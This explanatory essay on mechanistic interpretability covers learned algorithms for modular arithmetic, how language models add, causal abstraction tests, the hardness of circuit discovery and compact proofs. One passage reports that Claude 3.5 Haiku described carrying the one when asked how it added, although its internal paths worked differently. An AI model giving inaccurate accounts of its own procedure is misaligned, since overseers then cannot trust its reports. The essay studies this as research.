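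The Pizza can be identified by its weakness on pairs of numbers that are opposite each other on the circle. Their midpoint is the centre, which is on every line, so it doesn't indicate the answer. On a clock face, for example, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have the same midpoint but different answers. The score for the right answer should therefore shrink in proportion to |cos(w(a − b)/2)| as the two numbers approach opposite positions, and it did in the networks with fixed attention. For a single circle in one such network, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula for 75%. That circle alone gave 33% accuracy, three circles gave 91%, and all six gave 100%, so the circles compensated for one another's weak spots.

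Many networks used neither procedure in a recognisable form. Of the one-layer networks that reached 100% accuracy, only 34% passed a strict test for a circular arrangement of the numbers. With two to four layers, between 6% and 12% passed. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a curve in three dimensions, and Zhong and colleagues left these for later analysis. Nobody had therefore written down a readable procedure for most of the accurate networks in their study.

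McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that all these networks follow one general plan. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a few remainders can identify a number. For example, a number that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 must be 10 modulo 91. A prime modulus such as 113 can't be split into smaller factors in this way, but each neuron can respond to a group of neighbouring candidates on one of the circles, and a few such groups have only the right answer in common. They predicted that the number of frequencies needed would grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, and found this in networks with different designs and depths.

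On this account, the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out the same plan. The plan covers more networks than either one does because it leaves out details such as how the neurons combine the two inputs. A separate question is how much detail a description must get right to count as the algorithm a model runs.

### A procedure that looked unreadable

Networks also learn to multiply modulo a prime, but for some time their method seemed much messier. When researchers broke the weights down into waves, they found every frequency instead of the handful they had found for addition.

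*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that earlier analyses had put the numbers in the wrong order. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 run through 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then repeat. In that order, multiplying numbers amounts to adding their positions. For example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁶, which brings us back to 1, the remainder when 2 × 4 = 8 is divided by 7. When the paper's analysis used this order, only a few frequencies remained, and this network also turned out to be adding angles.

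A mathematician would have known to try this ordering, because these positions, called discrete logarithms, are a standard tool. Nobody has such a tool for translation or image recognition, and a simple procedure there could look just as messy to anyone who did not know how to arrange the data.

### Addition in language models

A general-purpose language model learns arithmetic from ordinary text. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, and Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how such models do arithmetic. Both papers included experiments on GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, two open models with between six and seven billion weights, but they describe the models' methods very differently.

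Nikankin and colleagues describe a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each push the model towards certain answers. When the model computes 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. No rule is enough to give the answer alone, but together they give 158 the highest score.

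To find the neurons, Nikankin and colleagues replaced parts of the model's activity during one sum with its activity during another and measured how much the answer changed. They found a circuit, a small part of the model that does most of the arithmetic. In Llama3-8B, the circuit reproduced 96% of the model's performance on sums that the model gets right. This result shows where the model does the arithmetic, but not which rules it uses. The evidence for the rules is that 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation matched at least one rule from a list the researchers had drawn up. A neuron counted as a match if its strongest responses overlapped sufficiently with the sums that the rule covers.

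When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the sums it covers fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and the effect on other sums was smaller. In Pythia, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined. These tests show that the model depends on the neurons for the rules, but the researchers did not test whether the written rules could replace those neurons.

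Kantamneni and Tegmark did make such a replacement. They propose that the models represent each number as a point on a helix, or coil. The helix combines a straight line, which gives the number's rough size, with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The circle for 10 gives the last digit. To add two numbers, the models turn these circles much as in the Clock.

They tested this on sums of two numbers below 100. First they took the model's representation of a number from one sum, inserted it into a run on another sum, and measured how much this raised the score of the first sum's answer. Inserting a helix with nine adjustable components instead had about 86% of the same effect. In GPT-J, they also fitted formulas based on the helix to the inputs of 4,587 important neurons, about 1% of the total. When these formulas replaced the real inputs, the model kept roughly 75% of the performance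 those neurons contributed.

This is good evidence for the helix, but the explanation is missing a step. Kantamneni and Tegmark could see the helices for the two numbers going into certain layers and the helix for their sum coming out, but they could not isolate the multiplications that would produce the sum's helix from the other two. They also found weaker evidence for the procedure in Llama3.1-8B than in the other models, and they accept that the models may combine it with other methods.

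The two descriptions overlap more than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to every answer ending in 8 follows both a rule and a wave that repeats every ten numbers. A rule about answers between 150 and 180 could likewise come from a slow wave or from the straight line. The remaining disagreement is over whether the many rules have a short common description. For addition, the helix seems to provide much of that description. For multiplying by 1.5, inserting the helix gave only 66% of the effect of the model's own representation, so the rules may be harder to summarise for that task. In April 2026, *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* still described a unified account of arithmetic in language models as an open problem.

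### Explaining more than one task

In March 2025, Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, an ambitious attempt to explain how a large model performs many different tasks. Jack Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was then in commercial use. They trained a substitute for part of the model, with millions of units that are easier to interpret than neurons, and traced which units influenced which others on a given prompt.

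For 36 + 59, the researchers found two paths in the model. One estimated the size of the answer, and the other used the 6 and the 9 to work out that it ends in 5. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as taught in school. A model's description of its own procedure can therefore be a readable and correct way to add, but different from what the model does.

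Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even for those it captured only a small part of what the model does. In a companion paper, the best substitute for a smaller research model matched the original's prediction of the next piece of text in about half of the test cases. Each diagram also covers only one prompt, so it is closer to a heavily abridged trace than to a procedure for every input.

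These percentages cannot be compared directly with the 95% for addition modulo 113, because that figure describes variation in the scores over every possible input, while these describe selected prompts or neurons. They do suggest that nobody has come close to writing out a whole language model as a readable program. *Are UFOs Real?* (November 2026) calls the internal representations of neural networks "still largely opaque" despite progress on particular circuits.

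### One picture, two networks

If nobody can read a trained network, its task may have no readable program, or it may have one that training did not find. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) describe a case of the second kind in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*.

Their example comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A small network produced each picture by computing the colour of each pixel from its coordinates. Visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and chose the ones they liked, and the program made the next generation by randomly changing the networks behind them. One result was a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues trained a network with the same layout, starting from random weights, to draw the same skull by gradient descent. The two pictures look identical.

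Since the only inputs are pixel positions, we can display what each neuron does as a picture. In the bred network, the pictures are symmetric from an early layer, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The whole network has only 24 distinct patterns. In the trained network, the neurons show an irregular patchwork through twelve layers, and the two halves of the skull match only in the final output. Changing one weight in the bred network can open the mouth or make an eye wink, whereas changing any weight in the trained network just distorts the picture.

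Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation "fractured" because it handles a single regularity in several places, and "entangled" because it mixes things that should be separate. They considered the objection that the order might be present but hidden, as it was for multiplication. They found no such order when they looked at combinations of neurons instead of single ones, or when they moved many weights at once in random directions, although the same kind of change to the bred network still gave meaningful variations of its skull. These results make a hidden order less likely, but they can't exclude one that would appear only under some other transformation.

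For this skull, a fairly readable program exists, and the trained network has the same behaviour without being readable in the same way. The comparison is weaker evidence about trained networks in general, because Kumar and colleagues closely examined only three of the thousands of interesting pictures that Picbreeder visitors discovered. Gradient descent also produced the orderly network for addition modulo 113. The skull network may differ because it was trained on every pixel and never had to draw an unseen part of the skull, so memorising the picture piece by piece was good enough.

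A network's internal structure can affect how it responds to further training, even when it makes no difference to the present output. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) trained networks further on only part of their inputs and tested them on the rest. One task was the function |x|, whose graph is a symmetric V. They built a network by hand in which a single weight sets the slope of both sides, then used only positive inputs to train it on new slopes and back to the original. Its answers for negative inputs deteriorated much less than those of ordinary trained networks. The same was true of bred networks compared with trained copies. The advantage depended on the new task being compatible with the old structure, and too large a change of slope could still destroy the symmetry.

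### Is deep learning a search for programs?

Some researchers think these findings point to a general explanation of why deep learning works, which is that training is in effect a practical way of searching for programs. Gradient descent tends to arrive at the same kind of result as Levin's search, a compact procedure made of reused parts, though it does not list programs as Levin's search does.

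The best argument for this is that networks give good answers on inputs they were not trained on, so they must be using some structure in the data. When researchers have looked inside networks, they have sometimes found structure of the right kind. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues examined InceptionV1, a network that recognises objects in photographs, and found that its car detector takes input from detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies. They also found that the network uses its detectors for simple shapes to recognise many different objects. The change from memorising to rotation in the addition network is an even clearer example.

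These examples are not a fair sample, because researchers choose tasks for which they expect to find a procedure and are more likely to publish when they find one. The argument from generalisation avoids this problem, but a program that captures regularities can still be far too long for anyone to read. So training may find programs, but that would not make the claim that they are readable any more likely.

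### Many rules with no shorter summary

Others expect that most learned behaviour consists of many small rules that have no shorter summary. Freeborn (2026) proposes a moderate version of this view in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*. He argues that networks capture real patterns, meaning that they compress the data and predict new cases, but that their competence is often spread over locally reliable fragments that no small set of principles unites.

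Training might produce this because a rule that improves the answers to some sums reduces the error immediately, even if it is useless for others. Nothing in the usual training objective requires the network to replace a hundred such rules with one. Nikankin and colleagues found that Pythia built up its rules gradually, and saw no sign of an earlier or competing method. Kumar and colleagues add an example from GPT-3, a language model from 2020. It correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers all three times it was asked, but gave 10 as the total for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese all three times. A single method for adding would not depend on what the objects are. These are only six attempts with an old model, though Kumar and colleagues point out that a newer model could answer all such questions correctly and still use separate methods.

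Multiplication modulo a prime is the best reason to doubt that a collection of rules is the simplest description of what a model does. It seemed to have no simple description until someone analysed it in the right way. A reported collection of rules is only the shortest description found so far, and by Chaitin's theorem it is almost never possible to prove that no shorter one exists. The rules for addition were also learned from correct sums, which have a short description, so a model that gets nearly all sums right fits a short description nearly all the time, whatever happens inside it. This doesn't apply to behaviour such as translation, where nobody knows of a short description of the right answers.

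A short theory of training could also exist even if individual networks have no short description. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, expect a theory that predicts overall quantities, such as how performance depends on network size. They compare it to physics, and the study of particular networks' mechanisms to biology. Such a theory would deliberately leave out most details, just as a theory of gases does not track every molecule. It could explain why training succeeds at translation without giving anyone a procedure for translating.

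### Features for which people have no concepts

A short procedure can still be unreadable if its steps refer to things people have no words for. The philosopher Florian Boge argues that networks develop "functional concept proxies", internal structures that do for a network some of what concepts do for a person, such as grouping cases that should be treated alike. Some of these proxies may stand for features of the data that no researcher has noticed.

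Boge's "actually smart Hans problem" is that a network may have found something real that scientists cannot understand, so that they get correct predictions without learning why those predictions are correct. The name refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the body language of people who knew the answer. Researchers often worry that a network succeeds by a similar trick.

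Networks may not learn the concepts people use, and the strongest support for this possibility is that people and networks face different demands. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) argues that people share concepts partly because they have to communicate and deal with many kinds of tasks, while a network only has to reduce its error on the task it is trained for. The paper also cites adversarial examples, which are tiny changes to an image that make a network give the wrong label. These indicate that networks rely on features that people don't attend to. A unit that responds to pictures of wings may therefore not stand for the concept of a wing.

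But people can learn new concepts, and may be able to learn some from networks. In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues at Google DeepMind extracted patterns of play from AlphaZero, a chess program that had learned by playing against itself. They showed examples to four leading grandmasters, all of whom then did better on new positions of the same kind. This only partly answers Boge, because a player can choose better moves without being able to state the idea behind them. But it does show that people can learn a feature before anyone has a name for it. There is still a practical limit, because a person can learn only a small number of the new concepts that a network might contain.

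### Turning networks into verified code

A readable program could be useful for AI safety as a replacement for the network. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro propose using machine learning to discover algorithms and knowledge, extracting these as ordinary code, and proving mathematically that the code meets a specification. AI systems could do the extraction and find the proofs. People would not have to trust those systems, because a short, simple program can check a proof however it was found.

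Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the extraction step for very small networks. Their method, MIPS, starts with a recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time and updates a list of numbers that serves as its memory. It works in three stages:

1. It replaces the possible states of the memory with whole numbers.
2. It records how each input changes the state, which gives a table of transitions.
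3. It searches for a short formula that reproduces the table, and writes the result in Python.

For parity, the memory has two states, the table has four entries, and the formula flips the state whenever the input is 1.

MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks on which Michaud and colleagues tested it. They also asked GPT-4, a leading language model at the time, to write programs for the same tasks. It solved 30, but not 13 of those that MIPS solved. This comparison is out of date, because AI systems have since become far better at writing programs. MIPS does not depend on code written by people, so it could in principle recover an algorithm that nobody has published. But the tasks had short solutions, and success on about half of them is little evidence that the method would work for a behaviour whose shortest program may be millions of lines long.

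This proposal doesn't need an implementation claim, because if the extracted code provably meets the specification, people can run it and discard the network, even if the network worked in some other way. It does need a specification, and a readable or at least provable program must exist and be discoverable. Translation has no specification, so a proof about a translation program could cover only narrower properties, such as that the program never sends data over the internet.

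Some people worry that extraction would also speed up AI development. An extracted algorithm could need much less computation than the network it came from, just as the one-line formula for addition modulo 113 needs much less than the addition network. If the same were possible for the abilities of large models, developers could use the freed computation to build more capable systems before anyone had made them safe. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge a related risk, that interpretability techniques could help people build more accurate systems as well as safer ones. Simon and colleagues hope their theory will support both safety work and better performance for the same amount of computation, and it is hard to see how it could support only safety work.

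The readable procedures that researchers have recovered from networks so far have not made AI noticeably more efficient. People already knew how to add, and the rotation procedure is much slower than ordinary addition. The worry is that someone will extract a fast program for a task that people can't already program, which nobody has done yet. Doing so would also be the first real test of Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal.

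## Whether a proposed algorithm is the one the model runs

People who keep using a network instead of replacing it with verified code usually want to predict its answers on untested inputs or after further training. To do that, they need a claim about which algorithm the network runs. If two algorithms give the same answers, nobody can tell from the answers alone which one it runs.

### The triviality objection

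Philosophers have long asked what it takes for a brain, or any physical object, to run a program. On a simple definition, an object runs a program if each of its states stands for a state of the program and it passes through them in the right order. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) credits Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) with the best-known objections. They argued that under such a loose definition, almost any complex object runs almost any program.

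Suppose a program adds 57 and 90 modulo 113 in three stages, holding first the two numbers, then 147, then 34. A rock in the sun warms from 20.1°C to 20.2°C and then to 20.3°C. Someone could declare that the first temperature stands for the pair of numbers, the second for 147 and the third for 34. By the simple definition, the rock would then count as having done the same sum.

This mapping covers only one run. If the first number had been 58, the program would have ended with 35, but no change to the rock both corresponds to changing 57 to 58 and makes it end in a state that stands for 35. David Chalmers developed a reply of this kind in 1996. In his account, a program's state has several components, and each must correspond to its own part of the object. The parts must also affect one another as the components do, even in runs that never take place.

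### Swapping values inside a network

Geiger and colleagues define this requirement precisely using *causal abstraction*. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if one can match its variables to parts of the network so that changing a variable always has the same effect as making the corresponding change to the network.

One example is a task that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. An obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches and answers yes if the two results agree.

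Let the four objects be a, b, c and d, each either 0 or 1. The following network, slightly adapted from one by Geiger and colleagues, does the task with eight hidden neurons. The first layer computes

p₁ = ReLU(a − b), p₂ = ReLU(b − a), q₁ = ReLU(c − d), q₂ = ReLU(d − c).

The sum p = p₁ + p₂ is 1 if the first pair differs and 0 if it matches, and q = q₁ + q₂ does the same for the second pair. The second layer computes

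r₁ = ReLU(p − q), r₂ = ReLU(q − p), r₃ = ReLU(p), r₄ = ReLU(q),

and the output is ReLU(r₁ + r₂ − 0.99r₃ − 0.99r₄). This is 0.01 if exactly one pair differs and 0 otherwise, so an output of 0 means yes.

To test whether the network runs the proposed algorithm, a researcher would proceed as follows:

1. Match the variable "the first pair matches" to the neurons p₁ and p₂, and "the second pair matches" to q₁ and q₂.
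2. Choose two inputs, such as 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, 0, 0, 0. The correct answer to both is no.
3. Run the algorithm on the first input, but take the result for the first pair from the second input. Now neither pair matches, so the algorithm answers yes.
4. Run the network on the first input, but replace p₁ and p₂ with their values from the second input, which are 1 and 0. Now p and q are both 1, the output is 0, and the network also answers yes.
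5. Repeat this with other inputs and variables, and count how often the two answers agree.

The share of agreements is called the interchange intervention accuracy. Here it is 100%, because everything after the first layer depends only on p and q.

The test can reject an algorithm that always gives the right answers. With objects coded as 0 and 1, the correct answer is yes exactly when the number of ones is even, so the pairing doesn't matter. A rival algorithm that compares a with c and b with d would be right on all sixteen inputs, but the network does not run it. The inputs 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 0, 0 both set all four first-layer neurons to zero, although a matches c only in the first input. The hidden neurons therefore can't hold the rival's first variable, whether a matches c, under any mapping.

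In trained networks, an algorithm's variables rarely match separate groups of neurons. When Geiger and other colleagues trained a network on the task in 2024, they could match the variables only after a rotation, which replaces the activity of single neurons with weighted combinations of several. They used gradient descent to adjust the rotation until the swaps gave the outputs that the algorithm predicted.

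### Several explanations of one network

Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) asked whether tests of this kind lead to a single explanation. They used networks and Boolean functions small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. They tried two strategies. In the first, they looked for a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then worked out what its parts compute. In the second, they started with an algorithm and looked for a place in the network that matches it.

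Neither strategy gave a unique result. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit had several possible interpretations. Several algorithms passed the swapping test perfectly on the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of the network equally well.

The network for comparing pairs shows how the first two problems arise. Each of its eight neurons can be kept or set to zero, which gives 256 possible circuits. Four of these give the correct output for all sixteen inputs, because p₁, p₂, q₁, q₂, r₁ and r₂ are essential but r₃ and r₄ are optional. The smallest of the four can also be interpreted in more than one way, because r₁ and r₂ are never positive together. Its last step could be OR (at least one is positive) or exclusive OR (exactly one is).

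Small networks may exaggerate the problem. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) took groups of neurons that explanations of language models might identify and tested every subset of each group on ordinary questions. Alternative subsets were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

### A mapping for almost every algorithm

The rotations that researchers use are linear, meaning they only take weighted sums of the neurons' activities. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the mapping can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that does the task, under fairly mild conditions.

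The main condition is that each layer retains enough information to identify the input. A sufficiently complicated mapping can then recover the input from a layer's activity, compute whatever the proposed algorithm would compute, and treat the result as something the network had stored. After a swap, the mapping only has to produce some activity that makes the later layers give the required output. Sutter and colleagues also assume that such activity exists for every output and that the network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps. The network for comparing pairs violates the main condition because its first layer discards the difference between 0, 0 and 1, 1, so no mapping could make the rival algorithm fit. Larger networks usually discard much less information.

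Sutter and colleagues then trained such mappings. In one task, the models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm uses the order of the names to pick one. With a non-linear mapping, it matched language models perfectly in the swapping test even when the models had random weights and could not do the task. The mapping must have been performing the computation that the test was supposed to detect in the model.

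This is the same problem as with the rock, despite the requirement about causes. However, the theorem guarantees that a mapping exists, not that anyone can learn it from examples. In a task like the one with two pairs, Sutter and colleagues proposed an algorithm that first copies one object and then computes the answer in a single step. The mappings they trained for it stayed near 50%, no better than guessing, probably because the mappings were too small. For the sentences, mappings trained on one set of names did badly on names outside that set.

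### Is there a fact about which algorithm runs?

One could conclude from these results that a network runs many algorithms at once and that asking for *the* algorithm makes no sense. Geiger and colleagues accept most of this. They think even a strange mapping meets the minimal definition of implementation, because it gives perfect control over the network in the algorithm's terms. They treat which algorithm explains the behaviour well as a further question, and think the answer depends on what people want to know. Méloux and colleagues consider a similar position, that an explanation only has to support accurate predictions and successful interventions.

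This seems right for some disagreements. In the network for comparing pairs, r₃ and r₄ reduce the output from 1 to 0.01 when exactly one pair differs, but they never change the answer, so a description of the algorithm can be correct with or without them. Similarly, the rotation procedure for addition modulo 113 and the more general plan that McCracken and colleagues found behind it are both correct descriptions.

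Other disagreements are factual, but the tests so far may not have revealed the answer. If someone forces r₁ and r₂ to both be 1, the output stays positive, which fits OR but not exclusive OR. Observing the network on all sixteen inputs could not have revealed this. *Position* (2026), a review of the assumptions behind interpretability research, describes similar gaps in published work. For example, in a well-known study of GPT-2 Small, researchers intervened on ten attention heads without stating whether these accounted for every route by which the model produced its answer.

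Stronger assumptions can also rule out rival explanations. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves that a known algorithm recovers a causal abstraction if many low-level variables, such as neurons, perform similar functions. The proof applies only where that assumption holds, but researchers can examine whether it does.

The most useful extra requirement is probably that a mapping must work on new inputs. Geiger and colleagues cite experiments in which a language model had to say whether a price was between two numbers. Researchers could better predict how the model would handle variants of the task, such as prices in Turkish lira, when they had used linear mappings to locate the right variables. An explanation based on the overfitted mappings for sentences would fail such a test. However, Sutter and colleagues report that some of their non-linear mappings generalised to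 unseen test data. Nobody has a principled rule for how complicated a mapping may be.

Exact causal abstraction also gives only a yes or a no. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) objects that this leaves no room for the partly correct explanations that researchers usually have. A swapping accuracy of 90% could mean that the network runs the proposed algorithm with occasional errors, or that it runs a different one that usually gives the same results.

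### The cost of finding a circuit

Even where a good explanation exists, finding it may take too long. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analysed the search for circuits in multi-layer perceptrons, the simple layered networks that also form part of most transformers. Their results include the following, where a circuit "works" if it gives the same output as the whole network:

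| What to find | Does it always exist? | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The smallest circuit that works on one input | Yes | NP-hard |
| The smallest circuit that works on every input | Yes | Harder still, by standard assumptions |
| A circuit that works on one input and contains no smaller one that does | Yes | Unknown |
| A circuit that works on one input, and one neuron it cannot lose | Yes, if removing all neurons changes the output | Polynomial time |
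| The fewest neurons whose removal changes the output on one input | No | NP-hard |
| Neurons that respond to one set of inputs but not to another | No | Polynomial time |

A smallest working circuit always exists because the whole network works, so at least one circuit does. That guarantee is no help in finding it. Adolfi and colleagues proved that the search stays hard in shallow networks, and that no efficient method can be sure of getting close to the smallest size. (All of this assumes that P does not equal NP, or similar conjectures.)

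Requiring a circuit to work on every input makes the problem harder, because even checking a proposed circuit is then difficult. It also changes which circuits qualify. In the network for comparing pairs, the neurons p₁ and r₁ are enough for the input 1, 0, 0, 0, and 64 of the 256 circuits work on that input, but only four work on all inputs. A researcher who tests a circuit on a few examples can easily find one that looks faithful but fails on other inputs.

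For the third search in the table, removing neurons one at a time until any further single removal would change the output might still leave a circuit that contains a smaller working one. For example, if two of the remaining neurons cancel each other out, removing either one changes the output, but removing both does not.

The fourth search is easy because the proof that a solution exists also gives a way to find one. Suppose we remove the neurons one at a time in a fixed order. The output is right at the start and wrong at the end, so removing some neuron must change it from right to wrong. Testing the halfway point shows which half contains such a neuron, and repeating this finds one among a million in about twenty runs. The circuit just before that removal works and needs that neuron, though many of its other neurons may be superfluous. Nobody knows a similar shortcut for finding an equilibrium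 of a game, even though every game is guaranteed to have one.

In 2023, Arthur Conmy and colleagues published a popular automatic method that tests components one at a time and removes those that have little effect on the behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues point out that this method runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to find the smallest circuits in general. They think it is better suited to the easy search, which would explain why published circuits often include unnecessary parts and fail on other inputs.

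Worst-case hardness doesn't show that the search is hard in the networks people train. Many NP-complete problems have solvers that do well in practice, and researchers could use these solvers by translating the searches for one input into SAT. Trained networks may also have a structure that makes circuits easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility, although they think the experimental evidence so far is against it. One such structure is redundancy. If a network has many working circuits, a search is more likely to find one, but the circuit it finds is less likely to be the only one.

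### Models whose program is known

Researchers can check their methods on a network whose algorithm they already know. In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind published Tracr, a compiler that turns programs written in a small language into the weights of a transformer. A researcher can compile a program that sorts a list, give the weights to a colleague or an automatic method, and compare the proposed explanation with the original program. The hand-written transformers for parity and prime factors could serve the same purpose.

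Researchers can also use such models to find tests that accept wrong algorithms, by proposing a wrong algorithm on purpose and seeing whether the test rejects it. Sutter and colleagues' experiments included a check of this kind on models with random weights, and the swapping test with non-linear mappings failed it.

Success on a compiled model is weaker evidence than failure. Compilers tend to give each variable its own place, whereas training often spreads variables over many neurons and adds noise. A method may therefore succeed only because compiled models are tidier. Rohan Gupta and colleagues built InterpBench to reduce this difference. It is a collection of transformers trained to follow known circuits, so their weights look more like those of ordinary models.

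### Proofs as a test of explanations

When no original program is available, two contradictory explanations may both look convincing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, mention two research groups that analysed the same model of an algorithmic task and proposed incompatible mechanisms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend *compact proofs* as a promising way to assess explanations. Researchers use an explanation to prove that a model is accurate, then judge the explanation by how short the proof is and how much accuracy it guarantees.

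Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on 151 small transformers trained to find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the transformers were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs. The transformers give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one and copy whatever they attend to, so they usually output the largest number.

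The longest proof consists of running the model on every input, without using this explanation. Shorter proofs use the explanation to cover many inputs together. For example, Gross and colleagues proved that such a transformer is right on 5, 12, 60, 31 if it is right on all the simpler sequences that keep the largest and last numbers but only one of the other two, such as 5, 5, 60, 31 and 12, 12, 60, 31. Wherever an explanation leaves something out, the proof has to assume that the missing part behaves as badly as possible, so a poor explanation leads to a poor guarantee.

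| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy, on average | Computing operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | about 140 trillion |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 95.3% | about 34 million |
| Also use the way attention grows with the number | 70.2% | about 2 million |
| The same, without separating parts that vary a lot from parts that barely vary | 34.9% | about 2 million |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The last two rows show the value of a better explanation most directly, since the proofs are about equally long but one guarantees twice as much. Gross and colleagues devised 102 kinds of proof in all. Among proofs that treat attention as depending only on the size of the number, the guarantee tended to be higher for models in which this was closer to being true.

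One has to consider length and accuracy together, because running every input gives a perfect guarantee and explains nothing. Two different explanations might do equally well by that standard, so a good guarantee does not establish that an explanation is the only correct one. But the comparison doesn't depend on anyone's sense of what looks convincing, and it covers every input, unlike a swapping test on a sample.

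The main obstacle is noise. The attention of these transformers is very close to the simple pattern in the explanation, and the small deviations mostly do no harm. To prove this with little computation, Gross and colleagues tried simplifying each of the matrices that produce the attention and assuming the worst about every small error. The resulting bound on the errors was orders of magnitude larger than their real effect, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors fail to build up. If so, a model may run a simple algorithm even though nobody can give a short proof that it is accurate. That would be a reason to settle for good estimates instead of proofs, as the Alignment Research Center, which funded the work, proposes.

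## What a failed search says about existence

Gross and colleagues found no short explanation for the harmless errors in their transformers, and suspected that often none exists. Many beliefs about undiscovered algorithms rest on this kind of inference, that something doesn't exist because people searched for it and didn't find it.

Suppose someone thinks, before a search begins, that an algorithm exists with probability p, and that the search would find it with probability d if it exists. The search fails if there is no algorithm, which has probability 1 − p, or if there is one and the search misses it, which has probability p(1 − d). These add up to 1 − pd. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the algorithm exists, given that the search failed, is

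p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

Let p be the probability, before a search, that the algorithm exists, and d the probability that the search would find it if it does. If p is 0.5, a failed search with d = 0.3 lowers the probability that the algorithm exists to 0.35/0.85, or about 0.41. A failed search with d = 0.95 lowers it to 0.025/0.525, or about 0.05. If p is 0.9 instead, a failed search with d = 0.95 still leaves it at about 0.31.

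When people disagree about what a failed search shows, they nearly always disagree about d, the probability that the search would have found the algorithm if one existed. This probability is hard to estimate, and the number of years a problem has been open is a poor substitute. If researchers had a 30% chance of finding the algorithm in each decade, independently of the decades before, five decades would give d = 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83. But if each generation tries variations on the same few ideas, the later decades add little, and d may stay close to 0.3.

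### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A recent test of such an inference concerns 3-SAT, a version of the satisfiability problem in which each clause lists three conditions, at least one of which must hold, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". 3-SAT is NP-complete, meaning that it is in NP and that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. With n variables, exhaustive search tries 2ⁿ assignments.

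In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*. It states that there is a constant c > 0, possibly tiny, such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2 to the power cn steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables.

Every improvement people had found fitted this pattern, lowering only the base of the exponential. An algorithm from 1985 takes about 1.618ⁿ steps (Cook 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*). By 2019 the records were 1.328ⁿ, and 1.307ⁿ for algorithms that make random choices (Gaspers 2019, *Exponential Time Hypothesis*). For 100 variables, these improvements reduced the number of steps from 10³⁰ to about 8 × 10²⁰ and then to about 4 × 10¹¹.

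Aaronson made the general argument in *Reasons to believe*, where he defends the view that P does not equal NP. If decades of research have failed to turn up an object, and there was no prior reason to expect it, he thinks it is usually a good strategy to conjecture that it doesn't exist. This amounts to a modest p and a high d. One of his examples was that half a century of work had produced no subexponential algorithm for any NP-complete problem. (Some problems restricted to planar graphs were exceptions, since people could solve them in roughly 2 to the power √n steps.)

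The strong version of the hypothesis says that no base below 2 is enough for every clause length. Ryan Williams, its best-known doubter, wrote in a set of slides, *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, that he believed it to be false. He called this a minority opinion, but joked that nobody would prove him wrong in his lifetime. He had a point, because a proof of either hypothesis would also prove that P does not equal NP, whereas a single algorithm could refute them.

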